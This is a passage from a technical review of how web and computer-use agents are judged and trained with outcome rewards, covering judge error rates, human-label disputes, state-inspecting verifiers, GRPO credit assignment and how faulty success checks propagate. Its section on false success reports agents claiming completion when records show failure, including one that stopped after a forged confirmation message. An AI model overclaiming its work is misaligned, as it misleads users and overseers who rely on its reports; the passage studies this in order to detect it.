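Rosset and colleagues tested the judges on CUAVerifierBench, which contains runs by one agent, Fara-7B, with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs, and reviewers hired through Browserbase labelled another 106. The table compares each judge's verdicts with the outcome labels. "Failures passed" is the share of failed runs that the judge marked as successful, and "successes rejected" is the share of successful runs that it marked as failed.

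| Judge and model | In-house: failures passed | In-house: successes rejected | Browserbase: failures passed | Browserbase: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

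The Universal Verifier passes far fewer failed runs than the older judges, but it also rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. That is probably a good tradeoff for training. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that passing a bad run can reinforce the failure, while rejecting a good one only slows learning, though it measures neither effect.

A judge with a low false positive rate can still pass many failures if most runs fail. The published rates imply that about 18 of the 106 Browserbase runs succeeded. The Universal Verifier would then have passed about 12 successes and 7 failures, so more than a third of the runs it approved would have been failures. WebVoyager's judge, running on GPT-4o, would have passed about 16 successes and 53 failures.

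The rows with GPT-5.2 are a control. Rosset and colleagues gave the older judges the same model their own system uses, to test whether their system did better only because its model was stronger. On the in-house runs, this change cut false positives sharply but raised false negatives from 24% to 44% for WebVoyager's judge and from 33% to 57% for WebJudge. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their system's advantage comes from its design.

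The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that both the judge's design and its model matter. On the Browserbase runs, the stronger model more than halved the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge and raised its false negative rate by only six percentage points. The Universal Verifier also depends on its model. When GPT-4o wrote and scored the rubrics, it passed 36% of the failed in-house runs, not far below the 45% for WebVoyager's judge on the same model.

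The test also favours the Universal Verifier. Its designer refined it over 32 experiments, scoring each version against the in-house labels, so the 1% false positive rate comes from runs that had guided the design. The Browserbase labels are not fully independent of the verifier. Reviewers first judged each run by themselves, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their judgments. The table uses the second set of judgments. Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier.

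The system rejected 62% of the runs that reviewers had considered successful before seeing its verdicts. Its agreement with those initial judgments was 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two reviewers working without the system agreed with each other at 0.57. Rosset and colleagues' claim that their system agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other holds only for the judgments reviewers made after seeing the verdicts. The reviewers may well have been right to change their minds, as the reviewer of the Brooklyn run clearly was. But some may have deferred to a detailed explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish these cases.

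Judges can do better in an environment that their developers control. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a judge for agents that use both graphical programs and the command line. Three people rescored a sample of the judged runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of 480 runs that the judge had accepted, they rated 475 as full successes and five as partial ones. Of 480 that it had rejected, they rated 25 as full successes. These results are much better than any on CUAVerifierBench, but the tasks, agents and mix of runs all differ.

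### Disputes over the human labels

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) tested 12 model judges. The most precise, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, meaning that 69.8% of the runs it approved had succeeded. The benchmarks' own rules reached 83.8%. However, the judges approved runs more readily, and the GPT-4o judge recognised 83.1% of the successful runs, compared with 55.9% for the rules.

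Extra evidence did not always help. In a test with the smaller GPT-4o mini, the judge's precision was 64.5% when it received the final screenshot and 62.1% when it also received the page's accessibility tree.

Judges have improved since. WebJudge on o4-mini reached 82.0% precision on the same runs, close to that of the rules. But it was strict, and its estimates of the agents' success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 for the rules.

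All of these figures assume that the experts' labels are right. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench labels as successes and judged eight to be failures. In one, the user asked for the item whose image was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened a listing whose image was a phone screenshot. If such errors are common, some of a judge's approvals are counted as correct even though the runs failed, and its real precision is lower than the published figure.

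The size of the problem is uncertain, because eight out of 30 is compatible with an error rate from about 14% to 44%, and the disagreement comes from one expert who applied Rosset and colleagues' definition of success. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label some of their runs, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them.

Models also disagree with each other, especially about why a run failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently labelled 150 runs, separating real agent failures from faulty checks and broken tasks. They disagreed on the verdict or the category in 74 of the runs.

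The WebVoyager protocol in *Scaling Web Agent Training* runs the judge three times and gets almost the same score each time. This doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a judge that always makes the same mistake would also be consistent.

### Agents that report success falsely

The answer "Done" in run B is a claim of success, and judges tend to believe such claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task when the records show it has not. On AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks that a program checks against a database, false success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models.

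Advani also examined why judges miss false claims of success. In customer-service tasks, agents sounded confident whether or not their actions had worked, and judges took the confidence as evidence that they had. In AppWorld, some agents read a lot of data, changed nothing and then claimed to have finished. Judges treated the long series of actions as a sign of success.

Browser agents also often declare success on tasks they have failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports tests in which researchers interfered with the websites. Four of six text-based agents ended at least 99% of these runs by declaring the task complete, and between 54% and 85% of the runs that agents declared complete were failures. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and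 stopped without checking the order's status. The interference makes failures more common, so these rates don't apply to ordinary browsing.

Coding agents also make false claims of success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the false claims it covers (69.3%) as overstatements of what the agent had achieved. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores false completion claims in the reports it publishes with its models, and OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding.

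Hiding the agent's words from the judge, as WebJudge does, doesn't solve this when the task is to answer a question, because the answer is the result. The judge has to read the answer and check it against evidence from elsewhere.

### Inspecting the machine after the run

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a judge on this principle in *VeriCUA*. After the agent has finished, the judge inspects the available files, databases and screens, writes a list of requirements, and then chooses its own checks until it has settled each requirement or run out of budget. It separates attested evidence, which is an observation of the actual state, such as a file or a database entry, from asserted evidence, which records only what the agent intended or claimed. An agent's message that it has finished is asserted evidence, and can never satisfy a requirement by itself.

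VeriCUA can also abstain. Sun and colleagues tested it on live Android and desktop machines against two alternatives: a model that receives only the request and the final screenshot, and a checking program that a model writes for each task. For runs that failed the benchmarks' official checks, the table shows the share that each method passed.

| Environment | Final-screenshot judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
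|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

Counting abstentions as failures keeps false positives down but discards some good runs. Access to stored data reduces abstentions. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided 45% of the runs from the screen alone and 82% when it could also read files and databases, with the same three false positives out of 41 failures. Across the three environments, it rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. In one case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Both alternatives passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage.

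Sun and colleagues did not test this live inspection on websites. For WebArena they had only recordings, and VeriCUA agreed with the official rules on 82.7% of runs, only slightly more than the best competing judge at 81.3%. On 23% of the runs, the recordings weren't enough to decide whether the task was done, so VeriCUA fell back on an ordinary judgment from the last few screenshots. The agreement rates are hard to interpret, because a judge that correctly accepts a rephrased answer is counted as wrong whenever the official rule rejects it.

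Sun and colleagues audited 814 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena. VeriCUA's verdict contradicted the official label on 81 of them, 57 of which came from OSWorld. A model from a different company then judged those 81 runs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the official label on 20, and gave an uncertain verdict on 10. Because a model did this check, the 51 runs are good candidates for human review but not proven errors in the official labels. The audit also can't find runs where VeriCUA and the official label are both wrong.

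The approach should work well on a self-hosted shop, where the judge could read the order's total from the database and compare it with the agent's answer. The answers "Done" and $14.90 would both fail. Run D would still pass, because VeriCUA instructs the model to write requirements about the final state and ignore the route.

When an agent works on someone else's site, a judge usually has only recordings of the run to go on. Even strong models still struggle to judge hard cases this way. *OSReward* (2026) is a collection of 1,019 human-labelled runs from web, mobile and desktop. Sun and colleagues report that a single call to Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 89.7% of all the runs but on only 69.7% of the 284 hardest. VeriCUA, running on the much smaller Gemini 3 Flash, scored 87.2% and 70.4%, and used roughly 350,000 tokens of text and images per run.

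## Training on the final outcome alone

Suppose the success check never makes a mistake. For the order question, it gives run A a reward of 1 and runs B, C and D a reward of 0. Training on that reward alone is still hard because on a long task the agent may almost never get a 1, and when it does, the reward doesn't show which actions mattered.

### Why long tasks yield few rewards

If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and one wrong step ruins the run, it completes a 20-step task with probability 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. GRPO compares runs at the same task, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which every run fails. With eight attempts per task, all eight fail with probability (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>)<sup>8</sup>, or about 35%.

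| Reliability per step | Steps | Runs that succeed | Groups of eight that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 59% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 90% | 50 | 0.5% | 96% |
| 95% | 50 | 8% | 53% |

At 20 steps, raising per-step reliability from 90% to 95% triples the success rate and nearly eliminates the useless groups, so a little more competence at the start of training helps a lot. But at 50 steps, the low end of the range that Hu and colleagues give for graphical-interface agents, more than half of even the 95% agent's groups are useless.

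These figures are rough. A real agent can often go back after a wrong click, so it will succeed more often than the formula predicts. But its attempts at the same task aren't independent, which makes all-fail groups more common on hard tasks. An agent that doesn't realise a shop's order history is behind an unlabelled icon, for example, will probably fail all eight times.

### How GRPO uses the final rewards

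Researchers had mostly applied GRPO to single answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WEBAGENT-R1*, extended it to runs of many actions. The agent attempts one task *G* times, and run *i* receives the reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>. The run's group-relative advantage measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

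Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

*L*(θ) = −(1/*G*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1/*T*<sub>*i*</sub>) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (1/*n*<sub>*ij*</sub>) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [min(*ρA*<sub>*i*</sub>, clip(*ρ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*<sub>*i*</sub>) − β*D*<sub>KL</sub>].

The sums are over the runs *i* in the group, the *T*<sub>*i*</sub> actions *j* in each run, and the *n*<sub>*ij*</sub> tokens *t* (pieces of text) that the model wrote to produce each action. The ratio *ρ* is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the agent made the run. Minimising *L* makes tokens more likely if their run had a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage was negative.

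The clip function keeps *ρ* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Wei, Yao and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so once a token from a good run has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further no longer lowers the loss. The last term, weighted by β = 0.001, discourages the model from drifting far from a reference version of itself.

If runs A to D form one group, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Run A's advantage is 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and the advantage of each other run is −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58.

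Every action in a run receives the same advantage. Run B made the same three correct clicks as run A, but training discourages them as strongly as the unhelpful "Done". In run C, only the last of five actions was wrong, but all five get −0.58. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, describes a more extreme case in which an agent makes one wrong tool call at the third turn, then takes dozens of correct actions, and all of them receive the same penalty.

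### Recovering credit by averaging

The group as a whole contains more information than any single run. If we add up the advantages for each choice the agent made, ignoring the division by run length for now, the result is quite sensible:

| Where the agent is | What it does | Runs | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting page | Clicks through to the account | A, B, C | +0.58 |
| Starting page | Answers at once | D | −0.58 |
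| Latest order's page | Scrolls to the total | A, C | +1.15 |
| Latest order's page | Stops with "Done" | B | −0.58 |
| Order total in view | Answers $41.90 | A | +1.73 |
| Order total in view | Answers $14.90 | C | −0.58 |

Run A's reward outweighs the penalties from runs B and C on the clicks they share with A. The stop in run B gets none of A's reward, so its total is negative.

This worked because the successful run took the same route as the failed ones. If the only successful agent had found the order through the shop's search box, each of the three clicks in B and C would have totalled −1.15, although nothing was wrong with them. Such accidents tend to cancel over many groups. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so an action that every run takes gets no net push, and an action gains only if the runs that include it succeed more often than the others.

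Training on the final outcome alone can take many runs. Suppose an agent succeeds 15% of the time when it sets a date filter and 10% of the time when it doesn't. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a trainer needs roughly 350 runs of each kind. If the filter raised success from 10% to 60%, five or six of each would be enough. But a long run contains dozens of choices, most with small effects, and the final reward is a single noisy measurement for all of them. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this reliance on one sample per run as a weakness of GRPO-style methods.

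Two things make this drawback tolerable. The model can combine what it learns across tasks, since habits such as setting filters before reading a list of results are useful on many sites. Trainers can also try to assign credit more finely, although *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparing individual steps adds its own noise.

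### Binary rewards on WebArena-Lite

Wei, Yao and colleagues tested how far the final reward alone could take two small models that read each page as HTML. They first trained the models to imitate 9,460 demonstration trajectories, which scripts had generated. They then ran GRPO on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the test set, with several browsers attempting each task in parallel from the same starting page. WebArena's own rules gave each run a 1 or a 0. The same rules scored the 165 test tasks:

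| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

The 3B model went from 33 successes after imitation to 56 after reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 16.7% to 53.3% on the code-hosting site but fell from 42.1% (eight tasks) to 26.3% (five tasks) on the forum.

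The 8B result is harder to interpret than the 3B result as a test of outcome-only training. WebRL, an earlier method that trained a separate model to predict outcomes, had reached 42.4% with the same 8B base model and some extra data generated by GPT-4. To make the comparison fair, Wei, Yao and colleagues started their reinforcement learning from a checkpoint that WebRL's developers had released. Part of the rise from 20.6% to 44.8% may therefore be due to WebRL, and the final score is four tasks higher than WebRL's.

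### A small model on live websites

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, applied the same idea to live websites, with an agent that works from screenshots. Their main model has 4 billion parameters. They measured it on Online-Mind2Web, the 300-task live benchmark that Xue and colleagues built alongside WebJudge, and on two others:

| Stage | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop (shopping) | WebVoyager |
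|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.0% | 33.3% | 52.6% |
| After 412 demonstrations | 47.0% | 48.7% | 60.2% |
| After reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks | 67.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |

The demonstrations came from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which scored 63.7% on Online-Mind2Web. After imitation training, the small model scored far lower on that benchmark, but by the end of training it outscored the larger model on all three benchmarks.

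A GPT-4.1 judge gave each finished run a 1 or a 0. Runs that failed because of repeated formatting errors received −1, and runs that hit the step limit received 0 without being judged. A weaker judge's scores misled the agent.

Part of the improvement depends on the software around the model. When Yang and colleagues removed the agent's earlier reasoning from its context, the Online-Mind2Web score in a shorter training run fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The agent normally keeps only the latest screenshot, so its earlier reasoning contains most of its information about previous pages. Rewards can't teach the agent to use that information once it has been removed.

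Training used about 54,000 runs, and the main stage took about 300 hours of Nvidia B200 processor time. Training also typically required 43,200 calls to the judge, which cost about $545.

### Starting from demonstrations

Nearly everyone begins with imitation because an agent that rarely succeeds rarely earns a reward to learn from. Wei, Yao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the 3B model without training it by imitation first. Its success rate started at 6.1% and fell slightly. They suspect that it rarely earned a reward because many of its actions were malformed, such as clicks that didn't specify an element.

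Yang and colleagues started with a stronger model, and it improved without demonstrations. But its success rate stayed about 10 points below that of the warm-started model throughout training. The gap was widest on the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web, where runs are longest. There, the warm-started model gained 22.3 points from reinforcement learning and the model without demonstrations gained 2.3.

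In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on thousands of cached and artificial websites. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's score on Online-Mind2Web from 28.6% to 39.2% and the 2B model's from 13.3% to 24.1%. Starting with imitation was critical for the smaller models but helped less as the models grew, presumably because larger models succeed often enough without it.

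More imitation doesn't always help, though. When Yang and colleagues used 1,900 demonstrations instead of 412, the model started fairly strong but soon stopped improving and finished below the one trained on 412. They suggest that heavy imitation leaves a model less able to change, but the larger set was also less carefully selected, so the number of demonstrations may not be the cause.

The 3B model in *WebAgent-R1* followed a similar pattern. When its demonstrations included long written reasoning, it started reinforcement learning at 24.5% instead of 20.0% but ended at 30.3% instead of 33.9%. Wei, Yao and colleagues think training on this reasoning made the agent try a narrower range of things. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so it needs some variety among them.

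### Discarding groups that all score alike

If the runs in a group all fail or all succeed, each has an advantage of zero. Yang and colleagues discard these groups and keep collecting until they have 48 groups of five runs with mixed results.

The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so the rule helps by making updates steadier. Without it, one round of training might contain 40 useful groups and the next only 10, and the smaller round would give a much noisier update. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, training without the rule was less stable and improved more slowly. The rule also steers practice towards tasks the agent can sometimes solve, because those tasks produce mixed groups.

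Filtering out groups in which every run succeeds or every run fails still wastes runs. Yang and colleagues trained for 140 rounds, which required 33,600 runs in mixed groups. They collected about 54,000, so more than a third were never used in an update. Kar and colleagues, who filter their groups in a similar way, collect 1,024 runs for every training step, with four attempts at each of 256 tasks. One training step takes about 28 minutes on eight B200 processors, even though the websites run locally. With only four attempts per task, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would fail every attempt at a 20-step task in about 60% of groups.

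### Lengthening the runs in stages

A limit on the number of steps also affects how often the agent earns a reward. A low limit makes runs cheap and leaves fewer actions to share the credit, but an agent can't succeed at a task that needs more steps than it is allowed. Yang and colleagues trained for 90 rounds with a limit of 15 steps and then for 50 rounds with a limit of 30. They compared this with keeping one limit throughout:

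| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |

As expected, the 10-step limit hurt most on the two benchmarks with longer tasks. The evidence for using two stages is weaker, since the staged schedule was ahead by only one of DeepShop's 150 tasks. Unless the single-limit runs also lasted 140 rounds, some of the staged schedule's lead comes from extra training.

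### Dropping the division by run length

Wei, Yao and colleagues use a loss with a factor 1/*T*<sub>*i*</sub>, which divides each run's contribution by its number of actions. An action in a successful 30-step run therefore gets a sixth of the weight of one in a successful five-step run. Yang and colleagues removed the factor because hard tasks tend to need more steps, so the division weakens the signal from the tasks where successes are rarest.

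In the example, runs B and D both failed. With the division, D's single action carries the full −0.58, while each of B's four actions carries about −0.14. Without it, every action in both runs carries −0.58, so B as a whole counts four times as much as D.

One drawback is that when a long run fails on its last action, every correct action before it now receives the full penalty. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile probably depends on how often long runs succeed. Yang and colleagues report no experiment that isolates this change, so the reasoning behind it is plausible but untested.

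### Learning only from the successes

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) avoids punishing correct clicks in failed runs like run B by training only on successful runs. It uses a binary final reward with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, and raises the probability of every action in a successful run. On the order question, the agent would learn only from run A. Run B's correct clicks would not be penalized, but neither would its decision to stop without an answer.

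The method raised an 8B model from 26.2% to 42.9% on tasks from websites it had never seen in training. Bai and colleagues drew on a pool of nearly 300,000 tasks. Tightening the step limit raised the best score from 38.2% to 42.9%, and Bai and colleagues suggest that shorter runs make credit easier to assign. These are the highest scores the model reached on the test set at any point in training, so they are slightly inflated. The reward didn't depend only on the outcome, because Bai and colleagues left out any step that had no visible effect on the page, even if the run succeeded.

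Yang and colleagues tried a similar method from their own warm start, and the success rate declined steadily to below 30%, while GRPO took the same starting model above 50%. They conclude that training an agent to imitate its own successes isn't enough on the open web.

*WebGym* shows that this does not always hold. The size of the task pool may account for the difference. When Bai and colleagues favoured hard tasks, of which they had fewer, their scores began to fall after about 36,000 runs, which they attributed to overfitting to repeated tasks. Yang and colleagues trained their agent on only about 2,200 tasks. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same tasks at both pool sizes, so this explanation remains a guess.

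### When the agent never succeeds

Discarding uninformative groups helps only if some groups are informative. Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MAG*, trained a 9B model on WebArena's sites to complete tasks and write a guide for the user at each step. After imitation learning, the model completed 6.9% of the test tasks. They then tried ordinary GRPO ten times, with various changes to the rewards and the order of tasks, but none of these runs produced a lasting gain. Discarding the all-fail groups didn't help because the model failed every attempt on most tasks.

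To give the model successes to learn from, they ran GPT-5.5 twice on each of the 407 training tasks and kept the runs that passed the check, which covered 139 tasks. They then added up to two of these runs to each group of six runs from the 9B model, still giving each run a single reward of 0 or 1. If the 9B model fails all six times and both GPT-5.5 runs succeed, the group's average reward is 0.25 instead of 0, and the model can learn from the group again. The success rate rose from 6.9% to 13.2%, or from 12 test tasks to 23.

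The improvement appeared when the agent chose from numbered elements on the page but not when it had to give screen coordinates. All versions of the 9B model completed close to 0% of tasks whose demonstrations took more than eight steps, while the commercial models completed 20% to 38%.

Outcome-only training can also fail to improve an agent on tasks it already handles. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO in 18 configurations on MiniWoB, a collection of short artificial interface tasks. The agent started at 49.1% success, and no configuration produced a statistically credible improvement. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, cut success to 33.3% and then to zero.

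The same set-up worked on other tasks, where success rose by as much as 22 points. Gan, Cai and colleagues chose those tasks because the starting model succeeded more often when it sampled actions from its own probabilities than when it always took the most likely action. Sampling finds successes that the model's default behaviour misses, and GRPO can then make them the default. The researchers recommend comparing the two success rates before training and expecting little improvement if sampling doesn't do better.

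The test is easy to run, but the evidence for treating it as a firm rule is thin. The main comparison used only 55 test episodes, and the interval for the best configurations ran from no gain to about ten points, so GRPO may have helped modestly without the study detecting it. The choice of training tasks also matters in other settings. *CUA-Lite* (2026) reports that GRPO raised a 4B model from 60.0% to 72.8% on held-out browser tasks after practice on offline copies of websites. On desktop tasks, the first training set its developers tried did not improve results on held-out tasks, but a different one did.

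## What a wrong success label teaches

Suppose the designer checks the order question with an address rule that passes any run ending on the latest order's page. Runs A, B and C each get a reward of 1 and run D gets 0, but two of the three successes are false. Training on these rewards first passes the error to the agent. If a developer then trains a reward model on the same labels, the error passes to that model too, and then to any step-level model fitted to the same outcomes.

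The arithmetic for these three stages is derived from the four example runs, and no experiment has followed all three stages on a web agent. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checks and found none that trained agents to test the effect of checking errors. Most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, mathematics and medical questions. The main exception is a comparison of judges on live websites.

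### The agent learns to arrive

With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the group's mean is 0.75 and its standard deviation is 0.433. Runs A, B and C each get an advantage of about +0.58, and run D gets −1.73. The table shows the total advantage for each choice, again without dividing by run length.

| Where the agent is | What it does | Runs | Sum with correct labels | Sum with the address rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
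| Starting page | Clicks through to the order | A, B, C | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Starting page | Answers at once | D | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| Latest order's page | Scrolls to the total | A, C | +1.15 | +1.15 |
| Latest order's page | Stops with "Done" | B | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Order total in view | Answers $41.90 | A | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| Order total in view | Answers $14.90 | C | −0.58 | +0.58 |

The agent still learns to find the order, and faster than before. But once the agent is on the page, every ending earns the same reward. Training reinforces the wrong figure in run C as strongly as the right one in run A, and it now encourages the early stop in run B. It discourages only run D, in which the user got the right amount.

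Which ending the agent learns depends largely on its starting habits. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) analyses two responses that a check accepts equally. If the trainer penalises drift from the starting model and trains to the optimum, the odds between the two responses don't change. Without the penalty, and if each task has its own parameters, the odds increasingly favour the more common response until every attempt passes. Wei, Yao and colleagues used a very small penalty in their web training, and Yang and colleagues used none. An agent that usually reports the amount would probably keep doing so, while one that usually writes "Done" could get worse.

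Training also loses its signal once the agent reliably reaches the order page, because every run in the group then passes, even if the agent gives the right amount in only a third of its runs.

### A discount favours stopping early

Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards so that the agent learns to take shorter routes. With a discount of 0.95 per action, a success after five actions is worth 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 0.815, at the first action, and a success after four is worth 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or 0.857. Run B therefore gets a higher value than run A because it skips the scroll that the user needed.

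GRPO can turn this small gap into a large one. Suppose a group has two runs like A and two like B, and each run's reward is discounted before GRPO computes advantages. The rewards differ by only 0.043, but dividing by the standard deviation gives each A an advantage of −1 and each B an advantage of +1, the same as if both Bs had succeeded and both As had failed. With a correct check, the discount doesn't cause this problem, because B earns 0 however quickly it stops.

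The GRPO formula that Wei, Yao and colleagues use has no discount, but it divides by run length, which has a similar, weaker effect. In the original group of four, each of B's four actions gets a weight of about 0.14 and each of A's five gets about 0.12. This effect disappears once every run passes, but the discount still favours B.

### A reward model trained on the labels

A developer who wants to train on thousands of tasks may not have a rule for checking each one. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) had this problem on WebArena because their system invented new tasks from the agent's failed attempts, and nobody had written checks for them. They trained a language model to judge each run from the request, the past actions and the HTML of the final page. The model output YES or NO, and the run got a reward of 1 if YES was more probable than NO.

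Qi and colleagues left out the earlier pages because HTML is long, so the agent's last action is the crucial evidence for the order question. The order page's HTML contains $41.90 in runs A, B and C, which differ mainly in what the agent wrote when it stopped. A reward model with correct labels could learn to compare that text with the page.

The address rule's labels give the model no reason to check the answer. A model trained to predict a label does best by outputting how often that label occurs among runs that look alike. All three runs that ended on the order page passed, and the one run that didn't failed, so the final page predicts the label perfectly. In this small sample, a correct answer goes with a lower pass rate, since both runs with a wrong or missing amount passed but only one of the two with the right amount did.

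A real training set would mix good rules with bad ones, and what the reward model learns would depend on the proportions. Suppose 30% of information-seeking tasks have an address rule and the model can't tell which ones. For a run that stops on the right page without answering, its best estimate of success is 0.3, so it outputs NO and in effect corrects the bad labels. If the share is 60%, it outputs YES, and the error spreads to the 40% of tasks whose rules were right. A model that can recognise the affected tasks, perhaps because they begin with "Show me", would copy the error on those tasks in both cases.

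Nobody has tested this with final-page labels, but there is evidence that trained judges copy their teachers closely. Yang and colleagues trained an 8B judge on 12,500 runs that GPT-4.1 had labelled, and it matched GPT-4.1's verdict on 89.8% of 500 other runs. That is a good result if GPT-4.1 was right, but the agreement rate also counts any mistakes the two judges share.

### A step-level model fitted to the outcomes

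One way to get step-level rewards without labelling individual steps is to train a model to predict, from a partial run, whether the run will pass. Each action's credit is how much it changes that prediction.

Before the agent acts, the predicted chance of passing under the address rule is 3/4. Once it opens the order, the chance is 1, because all three runs that got there passed, and nothing it does on the page changes that. With correct labels, the chance starts at 1/4, rises to 1/3 on the order page and to 1/2 when the total is in view, and then goes to 1 or 0 depending on whether the answer is right.

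| Action | Credit with correct labels | Credit with the address rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks through to the order | +0.08 | +0.25 |
| Answers at once (D) | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Scrolls to the total | +0.17 | 0 |
| Stops with "Done" (B) | −0.33 | 0 |
| Answers $41.90 (A) | +0.50 | 0 |
| Answers $14.90 (C) | −0.50 | 0 |

The step-level model assigns full value to reaching the page and none to extracting the answer. Its scores look more detailed than the outcome label but contain no independent information about what the user wanted, so a trainer who combines the two signals counts the same mistake twice.

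This third stage is also untested on web tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe step-level reward models that went wrong on reasoning problems. In one experiment, a model trained against such a scorer lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its responses. The scorer had learned to reward a writing style, which is a different fault from inheriting bad outcome labels.

### How many recorded successes are genuine

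A judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the judge's error rates. If *p* is the share of runs that truly succeed, *FP* the share of failures that the judge passes and *FN* the share of successes that it rejects, then

precision = *p*(1 − *FN*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *FN*) + (1 − *p*)*FP*].

Rosset and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 24% for WebVoyager's judge on GPT-4o. If an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, a judge with those rates passes about 23 of the 30 successes and about 32 of the 70 failures, so only 42% of its recorded successes are genuine. With the Universal Verifier's in-house rates of 1% false positives and 32% false negatives, the judge passes about 20 successes and one failure, so about 97% are genuine.

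The next table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger agents. It also includes the Universal Verifier's rates on the Browserbase runs, which were not used to design the verifier.

| Runs that truly succeed | WebVoyager's judge (45%, 24%) | Universal Verifier, in-house (1%, 32%) | Universal Verifier, Browserbase (8%, 31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 88% | 49% |
| 30% | 42% | 97% | 79% |
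| 60% | 72% | 99% | 93% |

Labels are least reliable when the agent is weakest, which is usually the start of training.

In Sun and colleagues' tests on desktop and scientific software, a judge that received only the final screenshot had similar false positive rates on OSWorld and ScienceBoard, but its precision was 68.2% on OSWorld and 42.9% on ScienceBoard. Based on their published rates, about 44% of the OSWorld runs had succeeded, compared with about 24% on ScienceBoard. The judge also recognised a smaller share of the successes on ScienceBoard.

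Precision matters most when a trainer keeps the runs labeled successful and has the agent imitate them, as Bai and colleagues did. With labels at 42% precision, more than half of the examples would be failures. The selection would still help a little, because the judge keeps 76% of the good runs and 45% of the bad ones.

For GRPO, a different quantity is more useful. Let *r* be 1 for a run that truly succeeded and 0 for one that failed. As Gupta and Joshi explain, the average reward the judge gives is

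*FP* + (1 − *FP* − *FN*) × *r*.

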